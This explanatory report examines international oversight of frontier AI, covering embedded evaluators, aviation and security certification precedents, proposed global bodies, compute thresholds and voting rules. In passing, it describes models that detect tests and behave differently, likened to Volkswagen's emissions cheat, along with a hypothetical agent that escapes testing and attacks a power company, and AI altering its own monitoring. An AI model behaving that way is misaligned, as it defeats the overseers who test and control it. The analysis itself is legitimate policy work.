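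Appia might eventually get its criteria adopted as international standards. Its parent organisation, the Joint Development Foundation, did this in 2021 with SPDX, a format for listing software components, which became ISO/IEC 5962.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators working in developers' offices now carry out the most thorough external checks of frontier models. This work has no agreed standard, and each company has negotiated its own terms.

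Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six people from METR would get access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

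OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms for three of these arrangements show how much they vary:

| Evaluator | Access | What is off limits | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with company hardware and office space | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
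| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods | Redactions, and limits on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and internal tests | Anything OpenAI declines to add | Redactions, and no results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to freely, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo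 can establish it independently.

Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* makes the more basic criticism that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Verifying a company's compliance with a standard requires that kind of check.

Redactions can also leave readers with a conclusion they can't verify. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much the company's AI development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to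 check, but said the details could help others go faster.

METR's finding shows that outside evaluators can correct a company's public account even when they can't publish everything, but a foreign government still has to trust METR. Transluce is giving its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This helps a little, but a committee with some foreign members would reassure other countries more.

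Transluce will also report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for outside evaluations. If other evaluators did the same, readers could at least see which companies allowed the most scrutiny.

### How ICAO checks governments

In aviation, countries have long relied on each other's safety checks. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards. A country that can't meet one is supposed to notify ICAO of the difference. Members generally have to recognise each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licences if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's.

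For decades, ICAO mostly took governments at their word. In 1992 the United States began assessing whether foreign authorities properly supervised the airlines that flew to American airports. ICAO started its own mandatory audits of governments in 1999. Its auditors ask every country the same kinds of questions, such as whether it has enough qualified inspectors and whether its accident investigators are independent.

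ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern" about a country. It can't ground an airline, but other governments can act on the warning. It published one about Thailand in June 2015, after finding problems with how the country licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai carriers that year. Thailand reviewed its airlines again under stricter procedures, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017.

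ICAO's audits have stayed credible because outsiders do them, other countries can see the results, and a bad result can cost a country's airlines money. An AI equivalent would audit national AI safety institutes and regulators rather than models. This would avoid sending model weights abroad, but it would miss a dangerous model that a generally competent regulator had approved, a problem aviation has also had.

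### How the 737 MAX damaged trust in American approvals

The country where a company designs an aircraft takes the lead in certifying it. Other countries then validate the certificate, often after checking only selected parts of the design. For Boeing's aircraft, they relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had decades of experience and a strong safety record.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA staff didn't know. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

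In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. A 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing another 157. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and European regulators followed a day later, while the FAA still maintained that it was safe to fly. The FAA grounded it on 13 March.

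A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA hadn't adequately understood MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Europe's regulator did its own safety review and test flights and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Other countries still use American certificates but do more of their own checks.

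Foreign regulators had trusted the FAA because of its competence and record, though they had no vote on its decisions. They lost some of that trust when they learned how much it had relied on the manufacturer and how slowly it had reacted. A regulator of frontier AI could come to rely on developers in the same way, because developers usually know far more about their models than any regulator does. Foreign governments that rely on an American approval would need enough experts of their own to notice when it was wrong.

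### Common Criteria's limited promise

Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is a method for evaluating the security of products like operating systems and smart cards. A company hires an approved laboratory to examine its product, and a national authority reviews the work and issues a certificate. About 30 countries have agreed to recognise these certificates, and those that issue them inspect each other's schemes. China and Russia aren't part of the agreement.

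The certificates have seven levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, based on how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Members used to recognise each other's work up to EAL4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to EAL2 and kept recognition up to EAL4 only for product types with jointly written requirements. They wanted results that were more comparable and less expensive to produce. A member can also refuse to recognise a certificate for national security reasons.

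This modest promise has lasted since 1998, even though the NSA runs the American scheme. Other members don't have to trust the NSA with their most sensitive systems, and they can inspect how it handles ordinary ones. Doubts about whether its certificates mean much have hurt Common Criteria more than the NSA's role has. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, and ten months later the Blaster worm spread through a serious flaw in the operating system.

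AI safety institutes could limit mutual recognition to tests for less severe risks. They might accept each other's tests of whether a model leaks personal data or helps with ordinary fraud, and keep tests for biological weapons national until they had more confidence in each other. Companies selling everyday AI products would get most of the benefit, since mutual recognition would not cover the greatest dangers.

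### What makes AI harder to check

A foreign tester rarely gets a copy of a leading model, because its weights (the numbers that make it work) could be stolen or misused. Testing over the internet protects the weights, but the tester can't be sure that customers get the same model. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which would identify the tested version without revealing it. Somebody would still have to inspect the developer's computers to confirm that the company was running that version.

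Some tests also contain dangerous information. Canada's AI safety institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding details such as successful jailbreaks or questions about biological weapons. A small group of cleared reviewers from several countries could read the withheld material, provided the countries trusted them.

Mutual recognition of test results can't solve the problem of models that behave differently when tested. Research by Apollo and OpenAI has shown that models may do this when they detect a test, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If a model can pass one country's tests this way, it can probably pass those of ten others that use the same method, so their agreement would add little evidence.

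Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel vehicles with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. EU countries accepted each other's approvals, so a car that passed in one could be sold in all of them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy when they measured emissions on the road, which led to the scandal in 2015. The equivalent check for AI would be to examine records of how models behave in ordinary use, which raises privacy problems and requires the developer's cooperation.

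Frequent updates to AI systems make their certificates outdated, and it is risky to let the developer decide which changes need a new test. Regulators approved the 737 MAX as an update of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, but they failed to understand a change to the software.

Finally, companies usually choose and often pay the people who check them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, and it needs both for its research too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business will evaluate Claude models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture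 also makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

Ordinary certifiers have the same conflict, since their customers pay them too. But an accreditation body can suspend a certifier that is too lenient, and other countries can challenge an accreditor that ignores the problem. Nobody has that power over the evaluators of frontier models. Six American companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, but a foreign government that doubted the auditors' work would have nowhere to complain.

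## What international bodies have been proposed, and could rival powers share one?

No international organisation is responsible for setting a limit on how dangerous a frontier model may be, or for checking that developers stay within it. Proposals to fill this gap range from giving existing standards committees more work to adopting a treaty that would oblige governments to stop a dangerous training run.

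| Proposal | Members | Votes | Subject | Binding force | Main reason to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing standards bodies (2019) | National bodies at ISO; engineers and companies at IEEE | Existing rules | Safe research and development | Voluntary unless a law, treaty or contract cites the standard | Long record, open membership |
| Groups of AI safety institutes (2024) | US allies, the US with China, or all of SC 42 | Existing rules for SC 42, none given for the others | Depends on the group | Voluntary | Government experts |
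| US-led forum (OpenAI, 2026) | Countries that follow the rules, perhaps including China | None given | Capabilities, oversight, incidents | Each government decides | Independent technical experts |
| UN institution (Call for Control, 2026) | Potentially all UN members | None given | Standards, verification, meetings when models cross thresholds | Undecided | Nearly every country could have a seat |
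| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | 38 founding members, including China and Russia | None reported | Cooperation, governance, help for poorer countries | Unclear | A voice for the Global South |
| Conditional AI safety treaty (2025) | Must include the US and China | None given | Models above a compute threshold | Binding on governments | Audits and inspections |
| Machine-readable risk labels (2026) | Any developer or buyer | None given | Bias, energy use, data sources | Mainly through purchasing rules | Buyers can compare products |

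Most of the proposals don't explain how members would vote. This makes them easier to endorse, because governments that would disagree about the voting rules can still agree that somebody should set standards. But the voting rules would determine whether one powerful country could block a limit and whether many small countries could impose one.

### Existing standards bodies

Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) made an early case for using bodies like ISO and IEEE. In a shorter article, Cihon notes that governments have often put standards into treaties, regulations and purchasing contracts. They could therefore spread AI standards without first negotiating a new organisation. The Future of Humanity Institute, which published the 2019 report, added that standards could help rival labs share information about threats without opening up all their research.

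This argument has held up fairly well. The United States and China both still take part in SC 42 despite their trade war, so nobody has to persuade either to join.

The approach is weakest for work deep inside a lab. Finadium's *FHI*, a summary of Cihon's report, notes that market forces alone won't spread standards for fundamental research or other work far removed from a sale. A hospital can refuse to buy an uncertified chatbot, but it can't see how the developer supervised the AI agents that helped build it, and it probably wouldn't know what to ask for. Governments, or the labs themselves, would have to insist on standards for that work.

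### Three groups of safety institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed dividing the work among three groups of countries according to what each group could agree on.

The ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration at a 2024 AI summit would set thresholds for frontier models. Most are rich American allies, so according to the brief, they would probably have similar values and work quickly. Other countries might voluntarily copy their standards, and the group could later submit its texts to SC 42.

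The United States and China would work on standards that build trust between them, such as plans for responding to incidents. The brief rated this arrangement high on expertise but only medium on legitimacy, since everyone else would have little say. It also said that China might not want to join a forum full of American allies, in which case the two countries could negotiate alone.

SC 42 would keep the subjects that benefit most from wide participation, such as terminology. The safety institutes would advise their national bodies, which often know a lot about standards but less about AI.

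Matching the subject to the group is sensible, and the three groups could work at the same time. But the plan depends on the allies accepting similar risks, which is more doubtful now than in 2024. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models, while the American testing framework is voluntary. The allies might still agree on how to measure a dangerous capability, but they could easily disagree about whether a company should face legal consequences for exceeding a threshold.

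### A forum led by the United States

OpenAI has proposed several versions of an American-led body. In May 2026 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, suggested a global organisation that China could join, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, made a fuller case in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he proposed a forum of government representatives and independent experts that would set standards, analyse risks and check the labs' commercial incentive to race.

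Altman also gave other countries a practical reason to join, since the forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. The IAEA offers a similar bargain by helping its members use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. For a country with no leading AI company, guaranteed access to the best models could be worth much more than a vote in a standards committee.

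This reward is also a weakness, because whoever controls access can withdraw it. A country whose hospitals relied on American models might hesitate to vote against the United States. The forum could reduce this problem by promising access under published rules and letting members appeal to somebody outside the American government.

SiliconANGLE also raises the problem of enforcement. Inspectors can visit an aircraft factory or a uranium plant, but outsiders can see little of what happens in a data centre. Analysts at the Brookings Institution argued that the G7 should accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement is enforceable.

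OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, proposes a softer arrangement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, quotes the company as writing that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law.

The September proposal responds to three problems, which InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) lists. Countries have different rules for evaluating models and reporting incidents, they find it hard to act together, and only a few have much expertise in frontier AI. OpenAI suggests three subjects for common standards:

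- **Automated research:** how to measure the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves, and their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.
- **Human oversight:** which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person.
- **Incidents:** how to classify, track and report them, with common levels of severity.

One company might report that AI writes 90% of its code, while another reports that AI saves its researchers ten hours a week. Nobody can tell from these figures which company is closer to automating its research. A shared method of measurement would make the comparison possible while letting both companies continue their work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* notes that OpenAI also wants secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators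 to warn each other about weaknesses.

OpenAI wants CAISI to run the process with institutes in ten other countries, including Kenya and India but not China. OpenAI says the standards shouldn't favour any country, but putting an American agency in charge makes their neutrality harder to believe, especially since people seem to distrust international bodies led by a great power. The American government's secrecy is another obstacle. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) acknowledged that the United States needs credible standards at home before it can lead abroad.

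By December OpenAI was proposing a stricter approach, with shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the exact limit or how to pass the check.

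One metric it suggests is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that consistently gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Two labs can compare their figures only if they use the same text and split it into words or word fragments in the same way. An international committee could settle those details fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble agreeing on the figure at which a company must stop.

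### A new UN institution

On 21 September 2026, the day OpenAI published its September proposal, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement at the UN that asks for tougher measures. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories that day, representing 20 countries and the European Commission:

| Region | Signatories |
|---|---|
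| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, the European Commission |
| Asia, the Middle East and Oceania | Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| The Americas | Canada |

The statement remained open to other leaders. The first list didn't include the United States, China, or several other important AI countries, such as Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea.

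The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment, which OpenAI's September proposal explicitly left out. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call countries together when models cross capability thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

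A UN institution could give almost every country a seat, including those that will never have a leading AI developer. The UN already has technical agencies, such as the one for aviation, that set standards and audit governments. The institution could be useful if it could call urgent meetings, even if it couldn't punish anyone. If a model reached a dangerous threshold, governments could compare what they knew before its developer released it.

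But the institution would need to know when a model had crossed the threshold. Companies in the United States and China hold most of that information, and neither country's government was among the first signatories. The signatories could require testing and reporting for access to their own markets, which might persuade some developers to cooperate. That wouldn't help with models that developers used only internally.

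"Explore" is also a weak commitment. A government can sign the statement without accepting any limit, paying for an agency or saying how that agency should make decisions. This probably helped attract countries as different as Denmark and Bahrain, but governments would still have to negotiate those difficult terms.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is closer to becoming a working institution. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. By November the organisation had 38 founding members. China had become the first to approve the agreement domestically, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World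 AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports.

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Under the agreement, it will uphold the UN Charter and promote international cooperation so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's account mentions no voting rules and no power to write technical standards, inspect developers or restrict models. EconoTimes reports that China wants WAICO to focus on practical partnerships and on building skills in the Global South.

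WAICO could help poorer countries play a bigger part in SC 42 as well, if it trained their experts or gave them computing power to test models. Guterres attended the signing and argued that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

China's central role is the obvious reason to doubt WAICO. China proposed the body, hosts it and has by far the largest AI industry of the countries named in these reports. A country that depends on Chinese training, computers or loans may be reluctant to oppose China's favoured text. WAICO could reassure outsiders by publishing its drafts, rotating its senior posts and stopping any one member from providing most of the budget. Under trade law, its standards would count as international only if any WTO member could join WAICO.

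Still, the Shanghai and UN proposals don't divide the world neatly into two blocs. Kazakhstan joined WAICO and signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement two months later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, had said that WAICO could become a leading international institution on AI. Countries like Kazakhstan might push the different bodies to use the same definitions and incident reports, to avoid having to follow two sets themselves.

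### A treaty that could stop a training run

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) make the most far-reaching proposal, in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Their treaty would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or compute. AI safety institutes would set and revise this threshold and test models at intervals during training, with access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member governments would have to make sure its development paused.

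Accredited private auditors would check the developers' security and management. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much compute each one used, so that a developer couldn't easily hide a large training run. Governments would track chip sales and look for unreported data centres. Scholefield and colleagues would prefer the treaty to cover military models too.

The compute threshold is a rough way to decide which models need attention. A standard approximation for the compute needed to train a language model is

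C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of computing operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would treat this model differently from one another. Their lowest thresholds for regulation vary 10,000-fold, from 10²¹ operations, suggested by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, suggested by the campaign group PauseAI. The model would be above Miotti and Wasil's threshold but below PauseAI's, which matches the one in the EU's AI Act.

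Any fixed threshold would also become less useful as training methods improved. Suppose developers needed only a third as much compute each year as the year before to train an equally capable model. The model in the example would take 2 × 10²⁴ operations after one year and about 7 × 10²³ after two. A treaty with a threshold of 10²⁴ would cover it at first but miss it two years later, though it would be just as dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues therefore leave revisions to the institutes, which could act much faster than governments could renegotiate a treaty.

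This is the only one of the proposals clearly designed to stop a dangerous model from being built. Unlike a voluntary standard, it would also hold less careful rivals to the same rules, which addresses a developer's fear of being overtaken by them.

The treaty depends on the United States and China both joining, and on testers being able to recognise an unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations are an immature science. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model may be able to answer hard biology questions and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Passing such a test therefore doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, though failing it is fairly reassuring.

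The burden of proof would therefore matter a great deal. Unclear results would lead to a pause if developers had to prove a model safe, but would let training continue if the institutes had to prove it dangerous. The treaty leans towards putting the burden on developers, since the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable. But it doesn't settle what happens if the American institute is convinced and the Chinese one isn't.

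Other researchers have suggested agreements that would be easier to reach. In a framework convention, countries sign a general commitment and negotiate the details in later protocols, as they did for climate change. Countries could start before agreeing on a threshold, though they might never agree on one. Robert Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organisation that would certify countries instead of models. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The threat of losing customers could make the rules effective, but the restrictions could also violate trade law.

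### A label that computers can read

Wasi and colleagues leave decisions about acceptable risk to national laws. Their "nutrition label" would be a file that a computer could read and check. It would have to include at least one overall fairness measure and one for particular groups, the energy the system uses under standard conditions, and a summary of where its training data came from. If a small model had learned from a larger one, its label would link to the larger model's.

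A Canadian hospital's purchasing software could then reject a product that did not meet Canadian rules, while an Indian hospital could apply different rules to the same file. Neither country would have to accept the other's limits. This is probably the easiest proposal for rival powers to share, and it could spread without a summit or treaty.

The label would do little about the greatest dangers, however, because its three main subjects don't include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Developers could add a field for each of these, listing the test, its date, the score and who ran it, but someone would still have to verify the entries. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system can behave differently on prompts that nobody tried during certification, which makes a label for AI less reliable than one for food.

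### Could Washington and Beijing share standards?

Supporters of a shared body often mention the IAEA, which the United States and the Soviet Union both joined in 1957, during their arms race. Their membership shows that rivals can build an institution together. But IAEA inspectors mostly check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't secretly making them, and the agency didn't stop either superpower from building thousands more nuclear weapons. The IAEA is therefore a better precedent for an American and Chinese agreement to limit other countries' AI than for one to limit their own.

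The US and China have begun by agreeing to communicate about AI incidents. In September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed notifying each other when an AI incident became a national security risk, according to Curi (2026), *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

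ABC News describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. ABC's report gives no definition of an incident, no deadline for a warning and no names of the officials who would send it. These details would matter if, for example, an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's computers. The United States might consider this an incident only once the agent had caused damage, while China would want to know as soon as it escaped. The US government would also have to learn about it from the company first, so China could wait as long for a warning as Australia did after the Medicare breach.

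SC 42's unfinished project on incident reports could fill some of these gaps, since both countries have a vote on it. They could add a severity scale with a deadline for each level, such as one hour for an attack in progress and a week for a failed attempt. According to Curi, OpenAI wants such standards to cover incidents during testing as well as after release. That scope would have included the Hugging Face breach.

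Testing models before release would be a natural subject for the dialogue, because both governments already do some of it. The two sides could agree on how many attempts a model gets at each task, which tools it can use, whether its safeguards are on, and what records the testers keep. Each could still write its own secret questions, and both could run a small public set of tasks to make their scores comparable.

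Shared methods like these would require each country to give up fairly little. A government could learn how dangerous its own companies' models were without telling its rival, and could still decide for itself what to do about the result. Countries could agree on many methods, though some would be too sensitive to share, because a good way to bring out a model's hacking ability is also useful to a hacker.

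A common limit would be much harder to accept, because it could change which country is ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American model scores 70 out of 100 on a cyberattack test and the best Chinese model scores 60. A limit of 75 would let China close the 10-point gap while American developers waited at the limit. A limit of 65 that applied only to new models would let the United States keep its model that scores 70, which China could never match. Each government would therefore have a reason to reject a limit the other liked, even if both thought some limit would make the world safer.

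Trump rejected calls to slow AI development because a slowdown could let China get ahead, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). China could just as reasonably suspect that a limit proposed by the leading country was meant to keep everyone else behind.

Some limits would affect the race less directly. Neither government gains much from a public chatbot that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, or from an AI system that escapes its developer's control. A rule against releasing such a chatbot would leave both countries free to build more capable models. They could also agree on rules for safe conduct, such as requiring companies to have a person approve any change an AI system makes to its own monitoring software. Chinese guidance already treats loss of control as a serious risk, so this kind of rule has a better chance of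 being agreed than a general cap on capabilities. Each side would still want a way to check the other's compliance.

Even if China and the United States agreed on the content of a standard, the choice of forum could be a problem. China would have little reason to join a process run by an American agency whose partners do not include China. The United States would probably be just as reluctant to work through an organisation in Shanghai. SC 42 is slow, but both countries already have a vote there. They could write a short testing or reporting method together and then submit it to SC 42, so that other countries could check it before it became an international standard.

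### One draft under three voting rules

Suppose a new international body had 40 members and wanted to adopt a threshold for cyberattacks. Under the draft, a developer whose model completed more than 60% of an agreed set of hacking tasks would have to pass a second test of its safeguards before releasing it. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the shares of AI capacity:

| Members | Countries | Combined share of AI capacity |
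|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 45% |
| China | 1 | 25% |
| Medium-sized AI powers | 8 | 20% |
| Other countries | 30 | 10% |

Within each group, the countries have equal shares. The body could give every country one vote, weight the votes by AI capacity, or require a double majority, meaning that the draft must pass on both counts. Assume that passing takes two-thirds in each case. The result depends on who supports the draft:

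| Countries in favour | One country, one vote | Weighted by capacity | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 6 medium-sized powers and 24 others | 78%, passes | 48%, fails | Fails |
| United States, China, 4 medium-sized powers and 10 others | 40%, fails | 83%, passes | Fails |
| United States, China, 6 medium-sized powers and 20 others | 70%, passes | 92%, passes | Passes |

If each country had one vote, 31 members could adopt the threshold over American objections. Most of them would have no frontier developers, so the rule would burden them little. The United States could ignore the result, as the EU, China and Russia ignored the Codex vote on ractopamine. The vote might still matter if the 31 members barred models that broke the rule from their markets.

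Weighted voting has the opposite problem. In the second row, the United States and China get their way even though 24 of the 40 members disagree. Those 24 might object that the threshold is too loose to protect them, or that the test is too expensive for their smaller companies. They would have little reason to see the standard as more than a deal between two great powers.

The double majority would prevent both outcomes. The Global Environment Facility, an international environmental fund, uses one when it can't reach consensus. A decision then needs the support of 60% of its member countries and of countries that provide 60% of its funding. A similar rule for AI would make a threshold more credible, because both the countries that build the models and most of the countries exposed to them would have accepted it.

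It would also give the United States a veto, since no draft could reach two-thirds of capacity without a country that holds 45%. China could block a draft with the help of a few other countries. Lowering the capacity requirement to more than half would narrowly remove the American veto. In the first row, if one more medium-sized power supported the draft, the supporters' share of capacity would rise from 48% to 50.5%, and the draft would pass without the United States.

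The organisation would also need a definition of AI capacity. Counting advanced chips might favour the United States, while counting AI users would give more weight to China and India. If votes depended on chips, a safety organisation would be giving countries another reason to build data centres. Counting chips would also require much of the same monitoring as the treaty.

It would make sense to use different voting rules for different questions. One vote per country should work for test methods and incident reports, where a good technical argument can change people's minds and losing a vote does a country little harm. A double majority seems better for thresholds, because a limit needs support from the leading AI countries to have much effect and from most other countries to be widely trusted.

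A double majority could lead to no limits at all, because a country that wanted none would only have to block every draft. The founding agreement could reduce this risk by including a temporary limit that stayed in force until members replaced it. A country that disliked the limit would then have to win enough votes to change it, though it might refuse to join.
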